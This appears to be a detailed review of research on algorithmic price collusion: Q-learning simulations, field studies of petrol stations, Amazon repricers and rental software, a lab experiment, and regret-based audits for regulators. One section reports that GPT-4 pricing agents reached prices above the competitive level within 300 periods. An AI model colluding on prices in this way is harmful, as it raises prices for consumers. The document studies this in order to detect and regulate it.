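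A made-up case in the linear market shows how both answers can be right. Both sellers charge 1.9 and earn 2.584 per period. Seller 2 drops to 1.8 after any period in which seller 1 charges less than 1.9. After its own cut, seller 1's learned strategy is to charge 1.3 for one period and then return to 1.9. If an experimenter forces seller 1 to charge 1.63 once, it gains 0.073 and then loses 0.164 over the next two periods. But most of that loss comes from seller 1's own poor choices after the cut. If it charged 1.63 once and 1.61 from then on, it would earn 2.657 in the first period and 2.592 in every later one, both more than the 2.584 it earns without cutting.

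Frick also found the pattern without deterrence in some individual runs of a faster algorithm. Every run that passed his one-period test showed the fall and recovery, so averaging over different runs did not create the pattern. But the pattern also appeared in about 20% of the runs in which the cut was profitable. The response in those runs was too weak to deter the cut, and it didn't get stronger with more learning.

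The 17.5% figure seems to contradict the average loss of only 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues found in the states their programs reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier calculation measures something different: what a program would gain by changing a single price and then following its learned strategy. Such small gains can add up over a longer plan. With a discount factor of 0.95, an improvement worth 0.9% of total discounted profit in every period comes to about 17.5% overall. Calvano and colleagues found average losses of just under 2% across all 225 states, so on this reading the results are compatible.

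The 1,024 pairs also trained differently from those in the original experiment, stopping after a fixed time and restarting from random prices every 10,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs as in the original, without restarts and until their strategies stopped changing. The one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4% on average. Longer training may therefore remove some profitable deviations, but five pairs are too few to show how often fully trained programs reach a true best reply.

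The programs miss these gains because they visit fewer and fewer states as exploration fades, and their estimates for the rest go out of date. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare the result to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player is right about what happens on the usual path and never tests its beliefs about anything else. Chica and colleagues make the same comparison for programs that lock in a high price before they have tried undercutting it.

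### Rematching programs with strangers

A program that had learned a general way to sustain high prices might also sustain them with a new partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this in the logit market with 20 prices. During training, the average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on costs. They then froze the programs and paired them with programs from other training runs that differed only in their random draws. Profits fell to the competitive level on average and stayed there. When the new partner had different costs from the old one, the profit gain fell by 72% on average.

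Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matches between their frozen programs. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It was about as low (0.138) when both programs came from pairs that had settled at the same price. Two programs from different pairs that had each settled at a constant price of 1.78 would keep charging it if they started there, but from most other starting prices they no longer return to it.

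Eschenbaum and colleagues explain this as overfitting, meaning that each program has learned the habits of one particular rival. Two of their pairs that reached the same high price responded quite differently to a forced cut. Overfitting makes the programs less dangerous in a new market, but it is little evidence of whether they punish. Two sellers using grim triggers at 1.74 and 1.82 would also fail to cooperate, because each would treat the other's usual price as a departure from its own.

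Eschenbaum and colleagues got high prices to carry over to new rivals by giving the programs less information. When each program could condition only on its own last price, profits against rivals it had not trained with were almost the same as in training, and at higher cost levels they were well above the competitive level. Such a program cannot respond to a rival's price cut once its learning is switched off, so in this case the high prices that carry over best cannot depend on punishment.

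Agents that did not train together can recover coordination if they keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues left learning on but exploration off, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% after rematching, then mostly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Turning exploration back on restored it fully. If prices changed hourly, 40,000 periods would take about four and a half years, and the firms would lose real profits while their agents relearned. A firm that replaced its software could therefore disrupt coordination for a long time, but not necessarily permanently.

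### Longer lists of prices

Real sellers can choose from far more than 15 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept training at two million periods and divided the same price range more finely:

| Number of prices | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.23 |

They expected this result, because the same amount of exploration has to cover many more states. But the programs with the longest price lists had probably learned very little about each other. A table has a million entries with 100 prices and eight million with 200. Even with 100 prices, two million periods update each entry twice on average. A program that had learned only how to respond to a rival that prices at random would charge about 1.58, according to den Boer and colleagues, and that price has an index of about 0.24. The remaining markup at 100 and 200 prices may therefore be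 left over from the start of training.

Calvano and colleagues trained their programs until the strategies stopped changing and still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. In the market where sellers take turns, Klein found price cycles with longer price lists, and these also stayed above the competitive level. A long price list therefore makes coordination harder to learn in a given time but doesn't reliably prevent it.

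### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues defend their interpretation by comparing programs that could benefit from punishment with programs that could not. They call high prices genuine collusion only if punishment sustains them, and spurious collusion otherwise. Their test market has identical products, a cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2.

Programs without memory, which cannot punish price cuts, almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they explored at random. They settled at much higher prices when they started with unrealistically high profit estimates and did not explore at random, but *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* classifies those prices as spurious.

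The researchers then gave the programs a memory of last period's prices and varied the discount factor. With random exploration, impatient programs priced competitively, and prices rose with patience until the programs earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. With the unrealistic starting estimates, prices were high even when the programs placed almost no value on the future. The patient programs that had explored at random punished forced price cuts, but the programs whose high prices were spurious did not.

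This is good evidence that the original high prices weren't simply due to a failure to explore, since such a failure shouldn't disappear when programs become impatient. The programs' estimates of later profit evidently help to keep prices up. But a program could correctly learn that a single cut leads to lower profits and still never discover a longer plan that is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore call the deterrence "incomplete", meaning that it is genuine for the one-period cut but spurious for the best plan.

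Researchers on both sides find high prices in the same market, at nearly the same level, and find that a one-period price cut usually loses money for the firm that makes it. They seem to disagree about how much more than a one-period cut a rival's response must deter to count as a punishment scheme.

Whether Q-learning agents really punish price cuts affects how long the high price would last against a better competitor. A firm would have a reason to replace its Q-learning software if another program could earn 17.5% more, although the extra profit might last only until the rival's software relearned. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues found that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed Q-learning. The simulated firms are also committed to the same algorithm, with the same settings and price lists, from the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues think real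 firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange this. Eschenbaum and colleagues suspect that less might be enough, for example if pricing specialists at rival firms knew how the others designed their programs and made similar choices.

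## Evidence from pricing software in use

In real markets, researchers usually see only prices, so they must infer which sellers use pricing software, what it does, and what prices would have been without it.

### What vendors sell

*Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) catalogues 185 repricing products from 130 firms. Vendors advertise 101 (55%) as using AI, 74 (40%) as learning demand and 50 (27%) as self-learning. Calzolari and Hanspach could not check these claims and suspect that some are exaggerated. They also counted products, not the sellers that use them, and left out software that firms build for themselves. The share of prices set by self-learning programs could therefore be well above or below 27%.

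Many of the other products follow rules the seller picks, such as staying €5 above the cheapest competitor as long as the price covers cost plus €5. Some vendors offer both kinds. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (Nazzini and Henderson, 2024) lists Informed.co and Aura under both rule-based and machine-learning tools, so an inspector who knows only which vendor a seller uses may not know what kind of program sets the seller's prices.

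The catalogue gives some idea of which mechanisms are possible. Half of the products can respond to particular competitors' prices, which a program needs to do to punish those competitors. The products advertised as learning demand may resemble the fitted demand curves that leave out rivals' prices, but the advertising doesn't show which variables they include. Calzolari and Hanspach add that vendors often train self-learning tools partly in simulated markets before selling them, which weakens the objection that learning takes too long.

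Fixed rules can also raise prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) shows that they can do so even when firms compete, if some firms can change their prices more often than others. For example, if a rival's software instantly makes the best one-period reply, a slower seller in the linear market can raise both sellers' prices slightly, as it would by committing to a price first.

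### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from structural breaks, which are abrupt and lasting changes in how a station sets its prices. Most of the breaks came around 2017.

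A station might adopt pricing software because it expects its local market to change, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The study therefore uses adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument for adoption by its stations. A decision at headquarters makes each station more likely to adopt, but should not depend on conditions at any one of them.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software did not raise margins at petrol stations with no local competitor. If the software merely tracked demand better, it should have helped those stations too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. The increase was 28% in two-station markets.

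Frick describes the increase as gradual, over a couple of years, and compares it to how long human sellers have taken to learn to collude. With hourly price changes, two years contain about 17,500 periods. That is 2% of the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs needed, and about a third of what Frick's faster algorithm needed. The stations' software is therefore unlikely to have learned collusion from scratch as those programs did. It may have been partly trained before the stations began using it, or the station managers may have taken two years to learn how to use it.

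The price data cannot show whether learning raised margins, because they do not reveal which algorithm each station used or whether neighbouring stations bought from the same company. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, notes that German petrol stations widely adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. Higher margins could therefore come from that developer's design, without any learning at the stations.

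### Amazon sellers and price resets

Several sellers often offer the same product on a single Amazon page, and most purchases go to the offer that Amazon features. A low price makes an offer more likely to be featured, so many repricing tools slightly undercut rivals.

Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares prices before and after sellers started using pricing software. The sellers' own prices fell by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Software vendors then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a seller's switch to resetting eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. If both market-price effects applied in full to the same product, its price would return almost exactly to its original level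 (0.903 × 1.114 ≈ 1.006).

A natural experiment supports the view that resets cause competitors to raise their prices. The repricing company that supplied the data sometimes had too many price changes to process and skipped scheduled resets. Competitors' prices were about 1.2% higher after resets that went through than after skipped ones.

A small example shows why resetting the price can be profitable. Suppose costs are zero, the cheaper seller serves the whole market and buyers purchase 20 − p units at price p, so the monopoly price is 10. The sellers take turns changing their prices, and seller 2 always undercuts seller 1 by 1. If seller 1 did the same, the price would fall to zero. Instead, seller 1 undercuts by 1 until seller 2's price reaches 5, then raises its own price to 16. Seller 2 then charges 15, and the undercutting starts again. Over this 12-period cycle, the lower price averages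 9.6, and the sellers together earn 89% of the monopoly profit.

Neither program in the example learns or punishes its rival. Seller 2 raises its price when seller 1 does because its rule ties its price to seller 1's at every level. Musolff finds that a model of sellers choosing among such ready-made rules fits the data better than the classic theory of price cycles. The model implies an average price at the monopoly level. So far, however, price cycling is fairly rare, even among products where at least one seller uses a repricing tool.

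The effect of pricing software on prices may also depend on how hard it is for shoppers to compare offers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports that when heavy algorithm use and high search costs occur together, prices are lower than the two factors would predict separately. Sellers in that paper's model also bid for advertising, which the pricing models in earlier sections leave out.

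### Landlords with the same supplier

Pricing software for rental housing raises a different problem, because many competing landlords buy it from the same company. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that landlords use a RealPage algorithm for nearly one in four US apartments in multifamily buildings.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, matched hand-collected data on which management companies had adopted pricing software to rents and occupancy in individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. The software made rents more responsive to the market, lower in downturns and higher in recoveries. But as more landlords adopted it, adopters also charged higher rents and had more empty units, which better tracking of demand alone would not explain.

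Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated renters' demand and tested whether competition or joint profit maximisation explained the rents better. A researcher who doesn't know the sellers' costs can't tell the two apart from a single price. In the linear market, suppose each seller charges 2.083 and sells 1.25 units. Competing sellers would choose this price if their cost were 0.83 per unit, and colluding sellers would choose it if their cost were zero.

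A change in demand can help distinguish competition from joint profit maximisation. If the constant in the demand curve rises from 2.5 to 3 and both prices go to 2.5, joint profit maximisation still implies a cost of zero, but competition now implies a higher cost of 1. Anyone defending the competitive model must then explain why costs rose at the same time as demand.

The test favoured joint profit maximisation among landlords who used the same software, but not between users of different software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that this added $25 a month to the average rent across 4.2 million units, or about $1.3 billion a year. Their slides from the same month give $53, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

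According to the slides, the test is also "not forensic evidence" of collusion or price fixing. It compares the markups that two models imply and does not show how landlords set their markups. Two sellers whose demand curves leave out the rival, and whose prices always move together, would also charge 2.083 in the linear market. The test would favour joint profit maximisation for them too, although neither is trying to maximise joint profit. Baek and colleagues' simulated Boston landlords raised rents through a related error.

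Independent learning fits the rental result less well. If each landlord's program had learned by itself to collude with its neighbours, the effect should not be limited to landlords who share a supplier. This is not conclusive, since two copies of the same algorithm can coordinate more easily than two different ones.

Pooled data could also explain some of the increase. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that sharing information can change prices even if landlords keep competing, and they are developing a method to separate this effect from that of coordination. PYMNTS, a business news company, argues that fixed capacity may explain why the estimated increase is small. When most apartments are full, a landlord has few vacancies for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so landlords compete less to begin with and gain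 less from coordinating.

### Did firms adopt the software together?

Harrington proposes a test for whether competitors coordinated their decisions to buy a supplier's algorithm. In his model, the software's legitimate benefit is adjusting prices to changes in demand that firms cannot track themselves. The supplier designs the algorithm to maximise what firms will pay for it.

If firms adopt independently, each will pay the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it. Raising the average price the algorithm sets reduces that difference. In a version of the linear market with many sellers, half of which use software that charges 1.761 on average, a firm without the software earns 0.031 more per period by charging 1.585, its best reply, than by charging 1.761. The supplier therefore does better by keeping the algorithm's average price at the competitive level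 and charging firms only for the ability to track demand.

If firms agree to adopt together, they compare the profit when they all have the software with the profit when none of them does. The supplier then acts as a cartel manager, and the average price rises as the cartel grows. Harrington's formulas give these average prices for the linear market:

| Share of firms with the software | Adopters, if they coordinate | Non-adopters, if adopters coordinate | All firms, if adoption is independent |
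|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.650 | 1.568 | 1.5625 |
| 50% | 1.761 | 1.585 | 1.5625 |
| 75% | 1.901 | 1.616 | 1.5625 |
| 100% | 2.083 | – | 1.5625 |

An investigator would therefore check whether adopters charge more when the adoption rate is higher, using differences between cities or over time. Comparing adopters with non-adopters is less reliable, because low-cost firms might be more likely to adopt. The main test can also mislead if high-cost firms adopt first, because adopters' average price may then fall as adoption spreads, even under an agreement. A software supplier could try to beat the test by making prices depend less on the adoption rate, but that would make its product less valuable.

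Harrington regards the German petrol study as a proof of concept because adopters' prices rose with adoption. But his model assumes that the supplier sets a fixed rule. If stations independently bought self-learning software and the programs then learned to collude, prices would also rise with adoption. Such a rise is therefore evidence of an agreement only if the investigator can rule out learned collusion, which requires some knowledge of the software.

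### When people decide whether to use the algorithm

Managers can refuse to use pricing software or overrule it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) tested how these choices affect prices in a laboratory experiment with 300 people. Pairs of participants sold an identical product at whole-number prices from 0 to 5, to 60 simulated buyers willing to pay up to 4. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round, and participants changed partners between games.

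The algorithm was a Q-learning program that had learned Pavlov in earlier training, with 4 as the high price and 1 as the low one, and no longer changed. Two copies would therefore stay at the monopoly price. One group had no access to it, another could hand over all pricing for a whole game, and a third could receive recommendations and ignore them. The average market price, meaning the lower of the two prices, was:

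| Group | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Delegation raised prices at first, but by the last game prices were highest among people who had no algorithm. Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the group and the game. In 44 of the 127 markets where only one seller had delegated, the other seller repeatedly undercut the algorithm by charging 3, then charged 1 when it did so that it would return to 4. A seller that always does this averages 105 per round, compared with 120 from cooperating, and leaves the algorithm's user with 15. In the experiment, users who faced this strategy earned about 21 per round, while users in the other markets with one delegating seller earned about 90. Normann and colleagues think the sellers who used this strategy cared more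 about beating their opponent than about earning the most money.

Participants who received recommendations often disrupted the return to a price of 4 after a price cut. The algorithm recommended 4 again only after both sellers had charged 1, but many participants charged more than 1 when it recommended 1 as punishment.

Firms are probably less willing than laboratory participants to give up profit to beat a rival, so the fall in prices may not carry over to real markets. But the experiment shows that an algorithm that colludes perfectly with a copy of itself can fail to raise prices when only some sellers use it. This agrees with the petrol study, in which margins rose only when every station in a small market adopted pricing software.

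### Language models as pricing agents

A seller can also ask a general-purpose language model to set its prices, with no training in the market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), using OpenAI's GPT-4 in a logit market like that of Calvano and colleagues. In each period, the model received recent prices and profits and its own earlier notes. Pairs of these agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, far faster than Q-learning.

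The wording of the prompt had a large effect on prices. Both versions included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but prices were lower when the prompt also stated that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. An auditor would therefore need a seller's exact prompt as well as the name of its model.

Much more capable models have replaced GPT-4, which dates from 2023. They may be better at sustaining high prices, but they may also be better at spotting a profitable price cut, so their prices cannot be predicted from the GPT-4 results. The results also do not apply to every language model, since the small one that Arslan and colleagues trained by policy gradient in 2026 did not learn to collude by itself. GPT-4 may have been so good at sustaining high prices because it had already been trained on a great deal of text about pricing and competition.

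### Which mechanisms fit the field evidence

| Finding | Explanations that fit | What the finding counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol margins rose only if all stations in a small market adopted | Learned punishment, linked estimation errors, correlated price tests, a common supplier's design | Better demand tracking as the only cause |
| Amazon sellers cut prices after adopting repricers | Undercutting rules, simple learners that compete | The idea that pricing software always raises prices |
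| Price resets led Amazon competitors to raise prices | Fixed rules that follow a rival's price | The idea that software must learn or punish to raise prices |
| Rents fit joint profit maximisation among users of the same software | A common supplier's design, correlated price changes, possibly pooled data | Collusion learned separately by each landlord's program |

The petrol result is open to the most explanations. Knowing each station's software supplier would help narrow them. An effect found only among one supplier's customers would point to the design of its software or to correlated price tests. If the effect also appeared between customers of different suppliers, it would be more plausible that the programs had learned to punish price cuts or that their estimation errors were linked. Researchers could distinguish these two by studying what happened after a station cut its price by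 mistake. A program that punishes should respond immediately and by more than the lost sales justify, whereas one with linked estimation errors and no memory would respond only as its profit estimates changed.

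## Auditing a seller's price data for regret

A regulator could require sellers to keep better records than the ones researchers use to study petrol stations or landlords. According to *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), which tools an authority can use to detect collusion depends on what it can see, from part of the price history to the full code and training data. The main proposal for auditing outcomes falls between these extremes, with each seller keeping a detailed log of its own prices and sales while its code stays private.

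*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing a seller's price data for regret, on the principle that a seller is not colluding if it charges roughly the most profitable price given what its rivals are charging. A seller passes the audit if its log shows low swap regret, meaning that it could not have earned much more by replacing each price it used with a better one. Algorithms that achieve this against any rival already exist, so each seller can meet the standard on its own.

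### From a price log to a verdict

In each period, the seller's program gives every price on its list a probability and then draws one. The log records the probabilities, the price drawn and the number of units sold. Hartline, Long and Zhang suggest that sellers could use cryptography to prove they drew their prices at random.

Suppose a seller in the linear market can charge 0.833, 1.25, 1.667, 2.083 or 2.5. It charges the monopoly price of 2.083 in 96% of periods and each of the other prices in 1%. Its rival always charges 2.083.

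The auditor first estimates what the seller would have sold at the prices it did not charge. As in Exp3, the auditor divides the units sold in each period by the probability of the price drawn, and enters zero for every other price. The seller charges 1.667 with probability 0.01 and sells 1.667 units when it does, so the estimate for that price is 1.667/0.01 = 166.7 in those periods and zero in the other 99%. The estimates average 1.667, which matches what the seller sells at that price.

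Next, the auditor takes each price p that the seller used and calculates the average gain from replacing it with another price q:

average of (probability of p) × [(q − c) × estimated sales at q − (p − c) × estimated sales at p],

where c is the seller's cost per unit. The auditor finds the best replacement for each p and adds up the gains. Replacing one price doesn't affect the profit from the others, so five prices require only 20 comparisons, although there are 3,125 ways to reassign all five at once.

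With a cost of zero, the best replacement for the price 2.083 is 1.667, which would have earned the seller 0.174 more in each period when it charged 2.083. Averaged over all periods, this adds 0.167 to the seller's regret, and its occasional tests of worse prices add another 0.016.

The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost, so it calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest result. It then adds a margin for statistical error and passes the seller if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target regret. With enough data, a seller whose regret is below r will very probably pass, and one whose regret exceeds 2r at every plausible cost will very probably fail. The margin is larger when the seller tests other prices less often, so a competitive seller can fail for lack of evidence.

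### Which costs are plausible

The audit's verdict can depend on the range of plausible costs. In the linear market, a seller's lost profit is the square of the difference between its price and its best reply. When the rival charges 2.083, the best reply for a seller with cost c is 1.667 + c/2, so the regret from charging 2.083 is (0.417 − c/2)². The table leaves out the small regret from price tests.

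| Assumed cost | Regret if both charge 1.9 | Regret if both charge 2.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.073 | 0.174 |
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| 0.54 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 0.83 | 0.022 | 0 |

If the target is 0.04, a seller fails when its regret is above 0.08 at every plausible cost. A regulator that accepts costs only up to 0.2 would fail a seller at the monopoly price of 2.083. One that accepts costs up to 0.83 would pass the same seller, since 2.083 is the competitive price at that cost. At a shared price of 1.9, the regret is between 0.04 and 0.08 even with a cost of zero, so the audit guarantees neither a pass nor a fail.

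The method of inferring costs comes from online advertising. Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos developed it in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) to infer what advertisers were willing to pay from their bids. They assume that bidders have low regret and look for all the combinations of value and regret that fit the data. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tested a version of this on bidders in an experiment, calculating each bidder's regret at every whole-number value from 1 to 60 and choosing the value with the lowest regret. An experimenter can compare such an estimate with the true value, but a regulator generally cannot. Using the method in an audit is also somewhat circular, because the auditor infers the seller's cost by assuming low regret, which is what the audit is supposed to test.

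*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, the 2025 sequel by Hartline, Chang Wang and Zhang, shows by simulation that a learning program can pass an audit at a high price when the auditor is unsure of the seller's cost. Two stateless Q-learning programs had true costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and could choose from 19 prices between 0.05 and 0.95. After a million periods, they had usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, this seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the auditor thought 0.3 was plausible.

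The programs in this simulation used the true costs and happened to reach prices that would have been competitive for a seller with higher costs. Requiring software suppliers to log the costs their customers enter, as the 2025 paper suggests, would therefore help in such cases.

The paper's broader reply uses two standards from US antitrust law. The audit would be a per se rule, so failing it would be illegal without any inquiry into the effects. Where costs are uncertain, the regulator would also investigate under the rule of reason, which considers the circumstances of the market, to narrow the plausible range of costs. This division seems sensible, but it brings back much of the work the audit was meant to avoid. The audit is most useful where costs are easy to establish, for example for a shop that resells goods at a documented wholesale price.

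### How much data the audit needs

Suppose a seller has k possible prices, the highest of which is P, and charges each with a probability of at least a in every period. Let r be the target regret and d the permitted probability of a wrong verdict. Hartline states that the number of periods needed is of the order of

(kP/(ar))² × log(k/d),

with sales measured as a share of the most the seller could sell. The exploration probability matters because the auditor divides by it, so a single sale at a rarely used price can change the estimate by as much as P/a. Errors for different prices can also add up, which is where k comes from. Averaging over n periods reduces random error only in proportion to the square root of n, so all of these quantities enter as squares.

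The amount of data an audit needs is proportional to (1/a + 1)², where a is the rate at which the seller explores each price. Cutting a from 10% to 1% therefore requires about 84 times as much data. If the seller explores for a fixed share of periods and divides them evenly among its prices, doubling the number of prices also halves a, and the two changes together require about 16 times as much data.

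Detecting small markups also takes a lot of data. When both sellers in the linear market charge the same price, regret is 0.64 times the squared difference between that price and the competitive price. To detect a markup half as large, the regulator needs a regret target a quarter as large, which again takes 16 times as much data.

Sellers could provide more information by exploring more. Hartline, Long and Zhang show that a wide class of good algorithms can be made auditable if they occasionally pick a price at random. But random prices lose money, and those losses count as regret in the audit. Suppose both sellers use the five-price list, normally charge 1.667 (the closest price to the competitive one) and test each of the other four prices 10% of the time. Each then has a regret of 0.174 from exploration alone, the same as when both always charge the monopoly price. If they test each of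 the other four prices only 1% of the time, this regret falls to 0.017.

A competitive seller should therefore explore at something like the lower rate. But with five prices, a target of 0.04 and 95% confidence, the error margin would then keep it from passing until its log covered about 40 billion periods. Even with a new price every second, that would take more than 1,200 years.

The margin is this large because it protects against extremely unlucky data. Ordinary sampling error is much smaller. For the seller at the monopoly price with 1% exploration, the estimated gain from switching to 1.667 has a standard error of 0.02 after about 1.8 million periods. Collecting that much data would take three weeks if the seller set a price every second, or 34 years if it set one every ten minutes.

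The 2025 simulation compares estimated regret with the threshold but omits the margin. By the paper's formula, the margin would have been about 150 at 95% confidence, compared with a threshold of 0.006, so the formal test would have failed every seller. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that their method needs a lot of data, recommend it for online markets with very frequent sales, and leave improving it as an open problem. The theorem shows that such an audit is possible in principle, but a regulator would need a much smaller margin to use it.

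### Prices the seller never charges

The 2024 version of the audit requires sellers to charge every price on the list with some probability. A shop might reasonably refuse, for instance because it always charges 2.99 and never 3.00. The 2025 paper drops this requirement by making the assumption least favourable to the seller about any price the seller leaves out. Because sales normally fall as the price rises, the auditor assumes an untested price would have sold as many units as the nearest lower price the seller tested. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes the highest possible sales.

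For the shop that charges 2.99, this assumption has little effect, because selling the same number of units at 3.00 would have earned only 0.01 more on each. The effect is large when the gaps between prices are wide. Suppose both sellers in the linear market always charge the competitive price of 1.5625. Each sells 1.5625 units, and the auditor has to assume a seller could have sold just as many at 2.5. That would have raised its profit from 2.44 to 3.91, so the seller fails the audit even though its true regret is zero. It would have to test some higher prices to show that they are less profitable.

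This puts the burden of proof on sellers. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that a more lenient audit would risk passing some sellers whose regret persists, because an auditor cannot rule out the least favourable case from the log.

Their version can also work without recorded probabilities if the program changes them slowly. The auditor then estimates the probabilities from how often the seller charged each price during a short window. They leave open how to check from the data that the probabilities change slowly.

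Both versions of the audit assess what happened in the market, not the program. Suppose a seller secretly tosses a coin on the first day to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the toss selects the competitive program, the seller passes the audit. The 2025 paper proves that no audit of the log can measure the regret of the whole procedure, because a single history contains no information about the program the seller would otherwise have used.

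### Why sellers may use private information

Hartline, Long and Zhang reject the idea that prices moving together are a sign of collusion, because competing sellers often respond to the same information. Hotels in a business district, for example, know that demand is higher during the week. In the linear market, suppose both sellers know that the constant in the demand curve is 3 on some days and 2.5 on the others. The competitive price is 1.875 on the busy days and 1.5625 on the rest, so the two sellers' prices move together perfectly although both are competing.

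Swap regret accounts for the sellers' information without requiring the auditor to know it. The auditor treats each price as a signal of what the seller knew and checks whether a different price would have earned more on the days the seller charged it. On the days when a seller charged 1.875, demand was high and its rival charged 1.875 too, so no other price would have earned more. A seller could still pass the audit by ignoring something it knew, because information that never affects its prices doesn't show up in the log.

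The sellers who alternated between prices of 4 and 10 had no external regret, so low external regret is too weak a standard for an audit. Private information gives sellers another way to keep prices high without external regret. In an example from the 2024 paper, the sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can tell which buyers value both products at no more than 0.5, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. This earns seller 1 0.178 per buyer. No single price would have earned it more than about 0.177, so it has no external regret. But charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 would have raised its profit by 0.013 per buyer, so it has swap regret.

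The 2025 paper constructs a market without private information in which one seller uses a mean-based learner and the other manipulates it. Both charge prices above the competitive level in a substantial share of periods and earn more than they could in any one-period equilibrium, even one with correlated prices. In the long run, neither has external regret, so both would pass an audit for it.

Requiring low swap regret can conflict with rules that forbid pricing programs from exchanging any useful information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that in some games, learners with low swap regret always end up making choices that carry valuable information about what their opponents are doing.

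A simplified version of their proof has a player with three options over 1,000 periods. In the first 500 periods, the options earn 0.5, −1 and 0. In the last 500, they earn −1, 1 and 0. The player doesn't know that a change is coming, so to be sure of avoiding swap regret it has to choose the first option throughout the first half, which earns it 250. In the second half it can choose that option at most 250 times, because beyond that it would have earned more by replacing the first option with the third every time. It must choose the second option in the remaining periods, of which there are at least 250, so it earns at least 250 in total. No single option would have earned more than zero over all 1,000 periods. The player's choices must therefore have tracked what its opponent was doing, although neither sent a message.

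Hartline and colleagues conclude that regulators should not ban all implicit information exchange between learning programs. They acknowledge that they built their games to be difficult and that the games may not be representative. In the linear market, the conflict disappears in the long run because low regret brings both prices to 1.5625, and a constant price carries no information. Their result is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it doesn't show that ordinary price competition requires programs to exchange information.

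### When demand or costs change

The audit allows demand to change in any way from one period to the next, as long as a higher price never increases sales. It compares each price with what other prices would have earned under the same period's demand, so a seller doesn't look collusive just for raising its price in a busy week.

As with the test on rents, changing demand should help an auditor detect a seller that only appears to have high costs, but an audit for regret can still miss one. When the constant in the demand curve rises from 2.5 to 3, competition can explain the monopoly price only if the seller's cost also rises, from 0.83 to 1. But a fixed cost of 0.92 comes close to explaining both prices. If each level of demand lasts half the time, the seller's regret at that cost is 0.0017, about 1% of its regret at its true cost of zero. An audit for regret would almost certainly miss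 an amount this small. A researcher would have a better chance of detecting the seller by estimating the demand curve and looking directly at the implied costs.

Changing costs can instead make competitive sellers fail, because the audit assumes that each seller's cost is fixed. Suppose the cost of both sellers alternates between 0 and 1.2, and they charge the correct competitive price each time. The fixed cost that best fits their prices is 0.6, which still leaves a regret of 0.09, so both would fail an audit with a target of 0.04. Sylvain Chassang and colleagues allow costs to vary in a related test for procurement auctions, but that test requires every bidder's bids. The regret audit would need a record of wholesale costs for a seller such as a petrol station, whose costs change all the time.

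### What a pass or a failure means

The audit holds rivals' prices fixed when it calculates what a seller could have earned. A seller that keeps its price at 2.083 because it fears a price war therefore has the same regret as one that keeps its price there because its program underestimates the profit from undercutting. If their costs are known to be near zero, both fail the audit. An auditor can therefore use it without settling the dispute over whether Q-learning programs punish price cuts.

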